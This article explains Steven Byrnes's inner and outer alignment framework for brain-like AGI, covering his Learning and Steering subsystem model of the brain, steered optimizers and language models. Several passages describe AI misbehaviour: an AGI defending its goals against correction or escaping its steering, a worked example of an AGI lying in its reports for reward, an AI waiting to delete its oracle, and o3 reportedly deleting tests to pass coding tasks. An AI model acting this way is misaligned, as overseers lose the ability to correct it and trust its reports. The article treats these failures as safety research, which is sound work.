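# Steven Byrnes's use of inner and outer alignment for brain-like AGI

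## The 2019 terms and Byrnes's two-part picture of the brain

Outer alignment and inner alignment are two problems in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from doing things their makers never intended. Programmers give a training process a target. Outer alignment fails when the target does not capture what the programmers want, and inner alignment fails when training produces a system that pursues something other than the target. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defined both terms for a training process that searches through many possible algorithms and may find one with a goal of its own.

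Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has used the same terms since 2020 for a different kind of system, brain-like AGI. This is a hypothetical artificial general intelligence (an AI with the full range of human thinking abilities) that learns and thinks by principles similar to the human brain's. The terms' meaning there depends on how Byrnes thinks the brain works, and above all on his distinction between the parts that start out knowing nothing and the parts that work from birth.

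### The definitions of 2019

Hubinger and colleagues begin by defining an optimizer narrowly, as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective represented inside the system. Results alone do not make something an optimizer. For example, a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer because the person who designed it did the searching.

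Training a neural network is a search in this sense. The usual method, gradient descent, gradually adjusts the network's numerical weights to improve its score on some criterion. Hubinger and colleagues call the method the base optimizer and the criterion the base objective. Many trained networks, such as image classifiers, run no search of their own, but a network could learn to plan by predicting where various plans would lead and picking the one that scores best. Such a network is a mesa-optimizer (from a Greek word for "below", as the counterpart of "meta"), and the criterion it uses to score its options is the mesa-objective. The mesa-objective is whatever criterion happened to produce good performance in training, rather than one that someone wrote.

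Outer alignment means making the base objective match the programmers' intended goal, and inner alignment means making the mesa-objective match the base objective.

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the inner gap with a maze. Suppose every door in the training mazes is red, and the base objective pays 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. On those mazes, an objective that pays 1 for reaching anything red gives exactly the same scores, so nothing in training favors one over the other. Now put the agent in a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors. It may navigate very competently to the red objects. The base objective can't correct this, because once training ends it plays no further part in what the network does. (As a looser illustration the paper offers humans, whom evolution selected for reproductive fitness and who sometimes choose to have no children.)

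Defined this way, the inner alignment problem arises only if training finds an optimizer, and Hubinger and colleagues thought developers might be able to prevent that. A brain-like AGI would plan by design, and Byrnes places the two gaps on either side of its reward function, the rule for judging how well things are going. Understanding why an inner gap remains requires some neuroscience.

### Learning from scratch

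Byrnes set out his model in "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety", a 2022 series of posts that he has since revised several times. It starts from a hypothesis about which parts of the brain are useless at first. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (2022), Byrnes says that a part learns from scratch if its early outputs are random garbage, helping the animal no more often than chance would, and become useful only through learning within the animal's lifetime. A neural network with random starting weights and an empty flash drive both fit this definition.

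Byrnes's view differs from the old blank slate because he assumes a lot of innate structure in the learning parts: the learning rules, the large-scale wiring, and the settings that make one region learn faster than another. He also doesn't count every lasting change in the brain as learning from scratch. For example, one circuit in the mouse hypothalamus makes a mouse more aggressive the more fights it has won. This requires a running tally, much like a variable in an ordinary computer program, and adding more tissue would not make the tally any more sophisticated.

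Byrnes hypothesizes that the learning parts of the brain are the cortex, the striatum (a structure beneath the cortex with a large role in motivation) and the cerebellum, defined broadly enough to include the hippocampus and amygdala. He calls these parts the Learning Subsystem and estimates that they make up over 90% of human brain volume. His estimate in the 2022 text was 96%, but he lowered it in July 2024 after concluding that he had claimed too much about two regions, the pallidum and the thalamus.

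The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the Steering Subsystem. Byrnes's *Two subsystems: Learning & Steering* (2022) compares it, in a 2024 addition, to "business logic", a programmers' term for code that implements specific practical requirements, such as attaching a particular form to every tax return from California. The genome's equivalents would be rules like "when cold, get goosebumps" or "if the view looks like a precipice, emit these signals". Some rules act on the body directly. Others steer the Learning Subsystem by sending it training signals, which is how the Steering Subsystem got its name. The most important of these signals is reward.

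Byrnes thinks human and squirrel cortex run broadly similar learning algorithms. But a squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts, while a human's rewards high social status, among other things, so the two animals acquire quite different skills and wants. People would write most of an AGI's Steering Subsystem themselves, and they could include drives that no animal has ever had, such as Byrnes's example of a drive to increase a certain bank balance.

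### Why no innate circuit can refer to debt

An adult's cortex contains a world-model, an enormous store of concepts that the brain uses to make predictions and plans. The concept of debt, for example, is a pattern of activity across some set of neurons. Which neurons these are depends on what the person has learned, so the genome can't specify a connection from them to a circuit for distress. Innate circuitry can respond to sugar on the tongue, but it needs some further mechanism to respond to debt, popularity or soy sauce.

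The designers of a brain-like AGI might want it to want to cure Alzheimer's disease, but the entries in its world-model are unlabeled, and early in training they may not include the concept of Alzheimer's disease.

The same reasoning accounts for an apparent redundancy in the brain, which processes each sense twice. Vision goes to the visual cortex in the Learning Subsystem and also to the superior colliculus in the brainstem. Byrnes would build an AGI the same way, and disagrees with the neuroscientist David Linden, who has cited this duplication as clumsy evolutionary design. Mice run from an expanding dark shape overhead, which is often a bird. The visual cortex may come to represent such shapes, but the genome can't specify in advance which cells will do it, so an innate escape reflex needs its own detector in a part of the brain that doesn't start out random. Conversely, no hardwired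 detector could have evolved for the smell of one particular tree, so an animal also needs a sensory system that can learn patterns like that.

### How a thought gets its score

In Byrnes's model, a large set of learned predictors called Thought Assessors connects learned concepts to innate circuitry. He guesses that there are hundreds or thousands of them, mostly in the striatum. Each one takes the current thought and predicts a single Steering Subsystem signal, such as salivation, goosebumps, a sweet taste, or crying. One of them, the model's value function, predicts valence, Byrnes's word for how good or bad a thought is, all things considered.

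The loop begins when the cortex produces a thought, which may be a plan, a memory or an interpretation of what is in view. The Thought Assessors turn it into a list of predictions, or scorecard. Thoughts take countless forms, but the scorecard always has the same entries, so hardwired circuits can take it as input. These circuits combine it with direct inputs such as pain or hunger and return an actual valence. If the valence is positive, the thought persists and can start to control behavior, and if it is negative, the cortex replaces the thought with another.

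Often the Steering Subsystem has no independent evidence about a plan. A person halfway up the stairs to fetch a sweater is still cold, and nothing good has happened yet. In that case the circuitry passes the guess through unchanged. At other times it overrides the guess. Write v(t) for the guessed valence at time t, V(t) for the actual valence and r(t) for a value that the hardwired circuitry computes on its own:

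- when deferring, V(t) = v(t);
- when overriding, V(t) = r(t);
- learning moves v(t) toward the V that arrives a moment later, perhaps 0.3 seconds.

Before an override, the predictor learns to anticipate it. Between overrides, each guess moves toward the next guess, which resembles temporal-difference learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning (training by reward). Over time, the guess comes to reflect the next override even when it is far off. Byrnes regards treating the two modes as separate as a simplification and expects real brains to blend them, for example by weighted average. In the 2022 version, and until July 2024, he called the actual valence "ground-truth value" or "reward".

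### The first bite of cake

Byrnes works through the whole loop using the example of prinsesstårta, a Swedish layer cake. Just before his first bite, he had no strong gut expectation. He might have said the cake would be delicious, but his Thought Assessors predicted only a mild reaction.

Once the cake was in his mouth, signals from his taste buds went to the gustatory cortex, where they became part of his experience, and to a nucleus in the brainstem. Innate circuits there combined the signals with his hunger and other factors to produce salivation, hormones and a strongly positive valence. The prediction had been too low, so correction signals went up to the Thought Assessors, which adjusted to predict something closer to this result the next time a similar thought came up.

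In Byrnes's account, the adjustment attaches, as a first approximation, to whatever thought is active, which here was roughly "myself eating prinsesstårta". From then on, that concept raised the predictions for sweetness, salivation and valence. Byrnes calls this process credit assignment, and it is how a concept comes to be liked or disliked. A rule that took sweetness as its input has now produced a reaction to an idea that the genome could never have referred to.

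Credit assignment involves no judgment about causes, and it is sometimes wrong. Byrnes illustrates this with a story from the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, who felt her stomach flutter on a date, thought it was love, and found out that evening that she had the flu.

Two years later he still wants the cake, and this shapes his plans. An idle thought of cake has slightly positive valence. The valence is higher for a possible way of getting some, higher still for a decision to get some, and highest for a fork on its way to his mouth, because in his past experience each of these has tended to come shortly before the next. Thoughts with higher valence displace thoughts with lower valence, so he tends to go from daydreaming about cake to making a phone call to get some.

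Byrnes says he has no rigorous model of this step. He originally suggested that the score tracks how strongly a thought activates the concept of eating the cake. The commenter Eli Tyre pointed out that vividly imagining eating it probably activates the concept more than looking up a cash machine on the way to buying eggs, even though the errand is more likely to end in cake. Byrnes rewrote the passage in January 2026. He now leaves open what marks a thought as a real plan, and assumes only that the brain contains some such marker and that the Thought Assessors can learn to use it.

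The Steering Subsystem can still override this. Suppose Byrnes feels sick on the day he means to order a cake for next week. The thought of calling the bakery triggers the prediction "this will lead to eating", the hardwired circuitry combines that prediction with the nausea, and the valence drops. He may well place the order anyway if the valence guess is strong enough, or if another thought, such as being a person with foresight, makes ordering more appealing. But the call will feel unpleasant, even though he knows he'll be fine by next week.

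### The evidence and the dispute

The split into two subsystems is better supported as a description of real brains than the details of the Thought Assessors are, but even the split is contested.

Some of the support comes from comparing species. According to figures Byrnes collects, the telencephalon, a division of the brain that largely overlaps with the cortex and striatum, makes up 87% of brain volume in humans, 79% in chimpanzees, 51% in chickens and 22% in frogs. He infers that flexible intelligence requires a greatly enlarged Learning Subsystem. That seems reasonable as a claim about what the tissue is for, but the figures hardly bear on whether it starts out random, because they fit just as well with a large cortex full of innate knowledge.

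Cell types are more informative. In *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, Chen and Macosko (2026) used published atlases of the mouse brain to compare the number of neurons in each region with the number of genetically distinct neuron types there. The atlases show the greatest variety in deep structures such as the hypothalamus and brainstem. Neuroscientists had long expected to find it in the cortex, where one estimate ran to 1,000 types. In the cortex, striatum, hippocampus and cerebellum, types increase more slowly than neurons because these regions grow by adding more of much the same few types, while in the hypothalamus, brainstem and pallidum, types increase faster than neurons. This is roughly what one would expect if one part of the brain ran a few general learning algorithms at scale and another held a long list of special-purpose rules.

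The preprint isn't independent confirmation, though, because its acknowledgments credit Byrnes with inspiring the subsystem idea and helping with the writing. The data also can't rule out a cortex that starts with some knowledge built in, since knowledge stored in the strength of connections between cells would not show up as extra cell types.

Adam Marblestone, who argued in 2016 that evolution gave the brain many specialized training signals, has endorsed the model in Asterisk. He cites work on mice that traces loneliness and mating to particular hypothalamic circuits. He also cites the fruit fly's roughly 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which look like separate assessors because they send signals to different compartments of the fly's learning center. Another of his sources is a 2023 mouse atlas by Chen and colleagues, and Chen and Macosko thank him, so these supporters form a fairly small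 circle. Marblestone calls the theory "far from validated in its details" and thinks that testing it properly would take very large brain-mapping projects.

Byrnes has more specific arguments for learning from scratch. The first is about granule cells, which mix their inputs in many combinations before passing them on. The human cerebellum has about 50 billion of them, more than half the neurons in the brain, and a genome of less than a gigabyte could hardly dictate every connection. In fruit flies, the equivalent cells are wired differently even in genetically identical animals. If the wiring is random at small scale, the cells that receive these signals have to learn what they mean. Byrnes also argues that the cortex looks much the same everywhere while doing very different jobs, which makes sense if it runs one general learning method on different inputs. His strongest reason, though,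 is that after years of assuming the hypothesis he keeps finding good explanations for other facts about the brain, which an outsider has little way to check.

Byrnes himself lists the schools that oppose his view. Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker hold that the mind contains innate cognitive modules, which evolution shaped for particular problems, and Byrnes expects them to reject his claim that the cortex begins with nothing useful in it. Other researchers speak of "evolutionary pretraining", comparing the cortex to a neural network that evolution has already trained once and that only needs refining in life.

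Evidence from newborns has so far not settled the matter. Byrnes cites a 2023 paper by Mark Blumberg and Karen Adolph, who argue that the cortex does not control a baby's movements at birth and takes over gradually during the first year and beyond. A commenter called Jan countered with experiments on animals with no visual experience, whose cortical neurons already responded selectively to lines at particular angles. In his post, Byrnes allows for learning before birth, perhaps from waves of spontaneous activity in the retina that serve as practice data. That may be right, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because a defender can attribute almost any early ability to learning in the womb or to the brainstem.

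How much innate knowledge the cortex has matters for alignment, but a few ready-made edge detectors would change little. Byrnes has conceded that some hardwired predictors inside a mostly learning circuit would make his hypothesis false without affecting the lessons he draws from it, since the circuit would still need a learning algorithm and training signals. An innate, fixed set of neurons for "other people's welfare" would matter more, because the genome could attach a drive to it directly, without relying on credit assignment to find the concept. An engineered system need not copy the brain in this respect anyway. Despite his objections, Jan accepted that a program that learned from scratch could end up working much as the brain does, and he doubted that whatever evolution had put into the cortex was strictly necessary.

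## Two views of what the inner and outer layers are

Byrnes first applied the term "inner alignment" to the brain in April 2020, without defining it. In *Inner alignment in the brain*, he described a cortex that learns and plans, and a "subcortex" (roughly what he now calls the Steering Subsystem) that sends it training signals. He asked what inner alignment problems such signals might cause in an AGI. Most of the post concerned other things, such as how imagining a spider can make a person's heart race, and one commenter asked which part was about inner alignment.

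"Maybe I'm abusing the term," Byrnes answered, and distinguished two senses. He had in mind the one that comes from reinforcement learning in general. In that sense, outer alignment is a match between what people want and the reward function, and inner alignment is a match between the reward function and what the system is trying to do.

The other is the 2019 sense, in which the standard is the criterion used to search over algorithms. Byrnes described this search as treating each candidate algorithm as a black box, and a candidate might be an agent bundled with its own reward function.

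In Byrnes's sense, the reward function is the standard that the agent's goals may fail to match. In the 2019 sense, it may be one part of whatever the search found, and the programmers may not know it exists.

Byrnes thought neither problem really came up in the mainstream AI of 2020. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, didn't plan toward a goal in the relevant way. DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, did look ahead, but programmers had written the search by hand, so it could only plan toward the goal they had coded. The cortex, however, forms its own explicit goals, such as getting out of debt, and works out how to reach them. Reward influences those goals without fully determining them, and Byrnes thought this justified extending the term.

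### Mesa-optimizers and steered optimizers

Byrnes defended the reuse at length that July in *Mesa-Optimizers vs “Steered Optimizers”*, after Evan Hubinger, the lead author of the 2019 paper, had commented on a draft. His name for the second kind of system was a steered optimizer: a learning and planning algorithm that people write by hand, and that a second system guides while it runs. He compared the two scenarios along these lines:

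| | Search over algorithms | Steered optimizer |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the inner algorithm | Nobody; the outer layer finds it | Programmers |
| What the outer layer does | Runs the inner algorithm for a while, scores it, then adjusts it by gradient descent | Watches the inner algorithm as it runs and sends it rewards or other signals |
| Training episodes | Probably millions | As few as one |
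| Readability without special tools | Unreadable throughout | Simple at first, then harder to read as the world-model grows |
| Goals of the inner algorithm | Possibly none, and unknown if it has any | It forms goals in response to the signals, but nobody knows exactly which |

The number of episodes differs because a search has to run a candidate long enough to score it before it can improve anything. Each run is very long if the candidate has to learn about the whole world from scratch. Evolution takes decades to score one human brain, which Byrnes compares to doing machine learning at one step of gradient descent per decade. A steered optimizer improves during a run, so a single long run could be enough, although he expected programmers to need dozens for debugging and tuning.

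Byrnes also suggested ways to steer the system other than reward. A person with good tools for reading the system's internals could add or delete goals directly, or programmers could build in a microphone button so that the concepts a spoken command activated in the world-model would become the system's goals.

The human brain fits both descriptions. Evolution searched over brain designs, so if evolution is the outer layer, the inner layer is the whole brain, including its innate drives. Within a lifetime, the outer layer is the subcortex and the inner layer is the cortex. The two views can differ on whether a desire is misaligned. For example, someone who loves diet soda wants something sweet, and an innate drive rewards sweetness, so there is little inner misalignment in Byrnes's sense. But the drink has almost no calories, so the desire does nothing for the reproductive success that evolution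 selected for.

### Refusing the drug

Byrnes's 2020 example of inner misalignment is a person who won't try a drug for fear of getting addicted. He explains why this is a failure by imagining that an all-powerful alien designed the human brain and wanted people to take the drug. The alien built in a detector for the drug's chemical signature, and when the detector fires, the person acquires the goal of taking the drug again. This sometimes works, but someone who understands the mechanism can avoid the drug so that the detector never fires. Byrnes thinks practically every productivity trick is a milder case, in which people manipulate the signals their own subcortex will send later.

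Avoiding addiction is fairly easy because a person acquires the goal only by taking the drug, not by thinking about it. Byrnes hoped that an AGI's steering could respond to imagined actions too. He later added a note that the brain does something like this through learned predictions, as when nausea makes the thought of ordering a cake unappealing.

A commenter on the April post had objected that the analogy with the brain is backwards. People want an AI's inner objective to match the outer one, the commenter argued, but they want to stop the outer objective in their own brains from corrupting the inner one, because they *are* the inner optimizer and want its objective to prevail.

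Byrnes replied that he had mixed feelings about being steered. If he tries a new food and loves it, his goals have changed, and he is delighted. But he would be reluctant to read nihilist philosophers if he thought they might make him stop caring about the future. In the comments on the July post, he said he would vow today to alter his own brain, if necessary, to keep finding it fulfilling to make the world a better place, but wouldn't mind if he stopped enjoying chocolate. His tentative explanation was that people protect goals about the outside world more than goals about themselves. The commenter wasn't convinced, and gave the example of wanting more people to have lasting relationships, a goal he would want to be able to revise in light of evidence.

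The reply shows that an inner optimizer may welcome some steering, but it doesn't remove the asymmetry. Programmers would be in the alien's position. If Byrnes's guess about outward-facing goals carries over to AGIs, an AGI would be most inclined to defend the goals that programmers most need to be able to correct.

The commenter who gave the example of lasting relationships also saw a possible advantage in this. A misaligned steered optimizer has a reason to escape its steering quickly, before its goals change, whereas a mesa-optimizer that has finished training can wait. The steered system might therefore make a clumsy escape attempt while people could still stop it. Byrnes didn't want to rely on that, because a system might not understand its steering signals until it was capable enough to plan around them skillfully.

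### Which process will produce AGI?

How people end up building AGI largely determines whether the 2019 definitions or Byrnes's are more useful. In July 2020, Byrnes called steered optimizers at least as likely as mesa-optimizers, or almost as likely. By March 2021 he was more confident, and he argued in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* that the search scenario was unlikely.

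He defined his target by three conditions. First, people write an outer algorithm that automatically searches for an inner one. Second, the outer algorithm does most of the design work, rather than tuning a few settings in code that people wrote. Third, the inner algorithm is an AGI by itself, so the outer algorithm doesn't need to run while the AGI answers a question. He considered any two of these plausible together, but not all three. In the series, he calls this scenario "evolution from scratch".

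Byrnes prefers the analogy "genome = ML code", where ML stands for machine learning. The human genome, which evolution produced, corresponds to the source code of a learning system, which engineers write. A lifetime of learning corresponds to a training run, and an adult to the trained system.

The best argument for search is that it has worked once. Evolution is the only process known to have produced human-level intelligence from nothing, and it required no understanding of how intelligence works. People have tried for decades to write an algorithm for human-level intelligence by hand and haven't succeeded. Byrnes accepts that if this is impossible, or would take hundreds of years, then AGI will come from search. Even if the search cost trillions of dollars and ran for decades, some government or company would eventually pay for it. But he doesn't think the algorithm is that complicated.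 He points out that nobody had GPT-3 in 2015 either, because the Transformer, the network design it uses, didn't exist.

Byrnes's own case starts with the fact that people designed all the famous learning algorithms themselves. Engineers who copy nature usually work this way too. The Wright brothers, for example, studied soaring birds but didn't use an evolutionary search to design their aircraft. Byrnes also argues that automated design suits algorithms that take little compute to run and are very complicated, such as an image classifier that has to recognize trucks of every shape and color. Learning algorithms take a lot of compute to run, and he thinks they rest on a few simple principles.

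When researchers do search for designs, Byrnes thinks the search contributes very little. In *The Evolved Transformer* (2019), So and colleagues searched a space of network designs that they considered large. Byrnes estimates that the search supplied 385 bits of information, equivalent to 385 yes-or-no choices. The system's human-written code, which handled tasks such as multiplying matrices and moving data between chips, contained far more. AutoML-Zero, the project he knows of that relies most on search, effectively found 16 lines of code, which its authors easily understood.

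These figures are good evidence of how researchers spend their computing budgets, but weaker evidence that people can write the whole algorithm, which nobody has yet done. Byrnes's confidence that they can comes mainly from his own reading about the cortex, and he said in 2020 that he could be wrong. His argument from cost seems stronger. In a 2026 FAQ, *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI*, he notes that even one large training run is expensive, so nobody can afford the millions or billions of runs that a search over learning algorithms would take. He thinks this is "very unlikely to change". He also says that few people still expect evolution from scratch, and that the view was more common between 2019 and 2021.

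In 2021 Byrnes had no idea which route would be safer. In the current text of the series, he calls hand-written code much more promising, because people could at least locate the world-model and the value function, and would write the reward function themselves. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he describes evolution as shaping human behavior in two steps, first designing innate drives and then leaving those drives to shape desires over a lifetime. AGI programmers would write the drives directly, which leaves only the second step. He gives this as one reason he is less pessimistic than Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent AI safety researcher who often uses the evolution analogy. Still, Byrnes believes that nobody knows what reward function to write.

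Hand-written learning code might not rule out mesa-optimizers. A reader of the series asked whether evolution from scratch could happen inside the part of the system that learns. If the learned content could implement any computation, a second agent with its own planning and goals might form there. Byrnes agreed that this was possible in principle, but in practice he expects the learned content to have a much narrower job, such as storing a world-model and answering queries about it, with no room for the machinery of a second agent. He therefore doesn't think "mesa-optimizer" is a useful term for brain-like AGI. His answer depends on engineers keeping the learned part that narrow, and he offered no argument that they would have to.

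### What language models change

Large language models don't fit neatly into either view. People wrote the learning algorithm, which matches "genome = ML code". But gradient descent produced whatever reasoning goes on inside the trained network, and the network's weights normally stay fixed while people use it.

In 2021, Byrnes cited GPT-3 as evidence for his view, since a simple algorithm designed by humans had learned a common-sense model of the world. In an update, he conceded that the trained network was itself a learning algorithm of sorts, found by an automated search, but he doubted that this kind of learning could be enough for AGI. That doubt now matters a lot, because a language model that reached AGI with its weights fixed would arguably meet all three of the conditions he had thought unlikely to occur together.

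He doubts this mainly because of where language models get their abilities. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text, and when people run it, its prediction becomes its output. Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 2* that nothing in the brain works like this. Someone who watches a skateboarder learns to predict what skateboarding looks like, but this doesn't produce commands to the legs. To imitate the skateboarder, the person has to want to, and in Byrnes's model wanting always traces back to reward.

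Byrnes attributes 99% of a language model's competence to imitation and illustrates this with made-up odds of getting a difficult proof right. A network with random weights has a 1 in 10^50 chance. Pretraining raises it to 0.1%, training on human or AI feedback raises it to 1%, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers raises it to 30%. Pretraining therefore accounts for 47 of the roughly 49.5 factors of ten in the total improvement, or 95%. That supports his general point, but someone who needs the proof may care more about the later steps, which raise the chance from 0.1% to 30%. He accepts that the balance could shift if companies greatly expand reinforcement learning, and says that people should then worry more about deception by language models.

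He restated the view in *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (2026). One reader found its argument about efficiency especially helpful: a model can learn from every token (a word or piece of a word) when it imitates, while reinforcement learning needs orders of magnitude more tokens to teach the model anything new.

Byrnes thinks imitation also limits what these models can do. In *A new version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety" is out!*, which announced the January 2026 revision of his series, he wrote that they can't really "figure things out" beyond what humans already know, the way human societies can. His practical example of something they can't do was founding a company and growing it to $1 billion in annual revenue over several years without human help.

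Soon afterward, the podcast host Liron pressed Byrnes on this in *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* (2026), saying that coding agents now did in half an hour what would have taken Liron a weekend. Byrnes said he was somewhat surprised by how capable the models had become. He withdrew his earlier claim that they would "plateau", since they clearly kept improving in some respects. He expected them to solve practically any new Olympiad problem because they had trained on tens of thousands of old ones. He even thought a model might invent a concept like schemes, a foundation of modern algebraic geometry, if existing knowledge was already very close to it.

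He didn't think a model could work with such a concept for months and build a field on top of it if the new knowledge existed only in its context window (the text it can take into account at one time) and never reached its weights. He imagined sealing millions of language models in a box for thousands of years with a virtual world to explore but no new training data. Humans in a comparable position invented science and the global economy, but he doubted that the models would.

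Liron suggested a workaround in which another process takes notes on what the AI has learned and starts a new training run every few days. Byrnes answered that companies had spent billions of dollars on specialized training data and had worked especially hard on coding, so progress there might not carry over to other areas. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why the workaround would fail. A commenter on another of Byrnes's 2026 posts, *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, similarly complained that he hadn't explained there why imitation couldn't lead to distant discoveries.

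Mathematics soon provided harder tests than Olympiad problems. Willison (2026) reported in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that an unreleased OpenAI model had solved ten problems, for under $2,000 each, on which the main result had not improved for at least a decade. OpenAI didn't disclose how many other problems it had tried. On September 8, Willison (2026) reported in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that another unreleased OpenAI model had resolved one of the seven problems that carry a $1 million prize. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who had been working on related problems with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, accused OpenAI of underhand conduct, and he and Alpöge hastily published their own results.

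These results count against the idea that language models can only do what humans have already done. The dispute may affect how much of the Navier–Stokes idea was new, but not the ten earlier problems. Byrnes's narrower claim, about building on new concepts for months or years, is harder to judge from solutions to individual problems. Proofs are also unusually easy to check, which makes mathematics well suited to reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning produced most of the improvement, Byrnes's estimate that imitation accounts for 99% of competence is out of date, and by his own reasoning the models have become more dangerous. Byrnes doesn't seem to have responded publicly to the autumn results.

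Even if Byrnes has underestimated language models, his definitions could still apply to their successors. He told Liron that if someone found a way for a language model to keep updating its weights with good new knowledge indefinitely, the model would become more alien and ruthless than today's models. Such a system would be closer to a steered optimizer, particularly if reward guided the updates. The clearest evidence against his assumptions would be a model with fixed weights that passed his test and ran a company for years without help.

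## Byrnes's 2022 definitions and the failures they sort

Byrnes worked out both kinds of misalignment in detail in *My AGI Threat Model* (2021), which describes how people might build AGI and how that could lead to catastrophe. It assumes a model-based reinforcement learner, an agent that learns from reward and plans by predicting the results of its actions. As in his later series, the world-model, value function and planner learn from scratch, while people write the reward function. The system keeps learning after deployment, because otherwise it couldn't pick up a new idea in conversation and gradually find out when the idea is useful.

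The planner uses the value function to compare options, so the system's goals are whatever the value function currently scores highly. Inner misalignment in this system is therefore a mismatch between the value function and the reward function.

Byrnes added that the inner gap was certain to exist, because the two functions take different inputs. The reward calculation might check only whether someone is pressing a button, while the value function scores concepts in the world-model. A person can dislike the idea that the universe is infinite, although no innate drive evaluates it. Conversely, a pattern you've never heard of might be rewarding, but you can't plan to get it until you have some concept of it.

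A commenter on the post objected that people don't want the two functions to be equal in the first place. Reward scores a moment, while value is supposed to take account of what comes next. Suppose an agent gets reward for being high up. At the top of a slide it is collecting plenty of reward, but the value of being there is low because it will soon be at the bottom. The commenter said that a value function is correct when it solves the Bellman equation, which in its simplest form is

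V(s) = r(s) + V(s′),

where r(s) is the reward in the present situation s, and s′ is the situation that follows. Byrnes agreed that he had been careless, and changed the post to compare the value function with the sum of rewards.

No learned value function will solve the equation exactly, so the commenter suggested a looser test in which its predictions must never be catastrophically wrong, however good they are on average. Byrnes replied with a design in which the AGI does nothing if an action scores below zero. Its value function could be badly distorted in most respects, as long as every catastrophic action scored below zero and the AGI was not motivated to undermine that arrangement. Both proposals depend most on accuracy about a few terrible plans, which are also the most dangerous ones to let the system try during training.

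### The definitions

The series gives the definitions in *The alignment problem* (2022), its tenth post. Outer alignment holds between the designer's intentions and the code of the Steering Subsystem, and inner alignment holds between that code and the Thought Assessors, especially the value function. Let R(x) be the total reward that an outcome x brings, and V(p) the value function's score for a plan p. Byrnes states the definitions in words, but they amount roughly to this:

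- Outer alignment: R(x) is higher than R(y) whenever x fits the designer's intentions better than y does.
- Inner alignment: V(p) equals the total reward to be expected from carrying out p.

(If plans are risky, the sizes of the rewards matter as well as their order.)

When an AGI has both inner and outer alignment, a plan appeals to it only if it can expect the plan to bring reward, and it can expect reward only for doing what the designer intended. Byrnes calls the result intent alignment, meaning that the AGI is trying to do what its designer meant it to try to do.

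Byrnes doesn't specify what the designer should intend, which he thinks is still an open question. Other researchers define an aligned AGI as one that tries to do what its supervisor currently wants, or shares the supervisor's values, or shares the collective values of humanity. Byrnes wants to be able to call an AGI aligned if it only wants to design a better solar cell and does so without taking over the world, provided that its designer intended this. By the same definition, an AGI built by maniacs to kill everyone would count as aligned if it wanted to do so, but Byrnes treats that as a separate problem. He also concedes in a footnote that a designer's intentions may be vague or incoherent, in which case it isn't clear what the reward function should match.

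### A worked example

The numbers here are invented for illustration and don't come from Byrnes. An AGI writes reports for a programmer who wants them to be honest. An honest report earns 5. A lie earns 10 if the programmer believes it and −10 if the programmer catches it, which happens 20% of the time. The expected reward for lying is

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−10) = 6.

A value function that predicts reward perfectly will score lying at 6 and honesty at 5, so the AGI lies without any inner misalignment. The reward function is at fault, because it gives a higher reward for a believed lie than for the truth.

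Now suppose the programmer improves the checks and catches every lie. Lying now always earns −10, so the reward function scores honesty above lying for every outcome that can actually occur. But the AGI thinks of a new kind of lie, and the value function still estimates its value at 6 because it resembles old lies. The AGI lies again, this time because of inner misalignment.

The programmer catches it, and the value function learns from the result. With a learning rate of 0.5, it moves halfway from its guess to the reward it received:

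6 + 0.5 × (−10 − 6) = −2.

Honesty now scores higher, 5 to −2. The system has corrected itself after one mistake, which is fine if the mistake was a misleading report. If the plan had been to disable the checks, the system would not have been corrected.

In 2025, the commenter Towards_Keeperhood suggested that a perfect reward signal would make inner alignment unnecessary, because the AI could consult an all-knowing oracle about each action and always pick the best. Byrnes replied in *steve2152's Shortform*, his page of short posts, that this works if the AI tries reversible actions without planning and undoes each one the oracle rejects. But an AI that plans could behave innocuously until it had a chance to delete the oracle, if the oracle can't read the AI's thoughts. Byrnes compares the idea that a value function is "supposed to" predict reward to a comment in source code, which explains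 why the programmer wrote the learning rule that way but doesn't affect what the program does.

### Two more names

In April 2025 Byrnes noticed that "specification gaming" and "goal misgeneralization", terms he had been using for years, meant more or less the same as his outer and inner misalignment, respectively. Specification gaming is earning a high reward in ways the designer didn't want. Goal misgeneralization is learning a goal that fits the training experience but leads to unintended behavior in new situations. He added both terms to the post, whose current version is called *The technical alignment problem*.

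Byrnes considered dropping the terms "inner alignment" and "outer alignment" because almost everyone else uses them for a search over algorithms, but he thought they gave a better mental picture. The alternatives have problems too. Nate Soares dislikes "misgeneralization" because it suggests that the AI has made a mistake by its own standards, when the AI may be content with its goal.

"Specification gaming" is also used in more than one sense. When people reported that OpenAI's o3 model had cheated on coding tasks, many called it reward hacking, which Byrnes treats as another name for specification gaming. He objected that nobody was giving the model rewards while customers used it. Rauno Arike proposed using "reward hacking" for training and "specification gaming" for any case in which a system satisfies the letter of an instruction, including a written prompt. Byrnes replied that if a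 customer writes "Please debug this code. Don't cheat" and the model deletes the tests, it has violated the specification outright. Under Arike's broader definition, specification gaming can happen without a reward function, so it no longer matches outer misalignment in Byrnes's sense.

Byrnes himself tells the two failures apart by asking what the reward function did. The failure is outer if it rewarded the AGI for doing the wrong thing, and inner if it rewarded the AGI for doing the right thing for the wrong reasons. This works when the reward depends only on visible behavior, as Byrnes mostly assumes in the post.

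### Outer failures

Designers have to turn their intentions into code. Byrnes imagines a team that wants its AGI to follow a 700-page philosophy book on what it means for an AGI to act ethically. Nobody knows how to turn such a book into a program that outputs a reward. He thinks researchers have instead looked for something they can score and that might be good enough.

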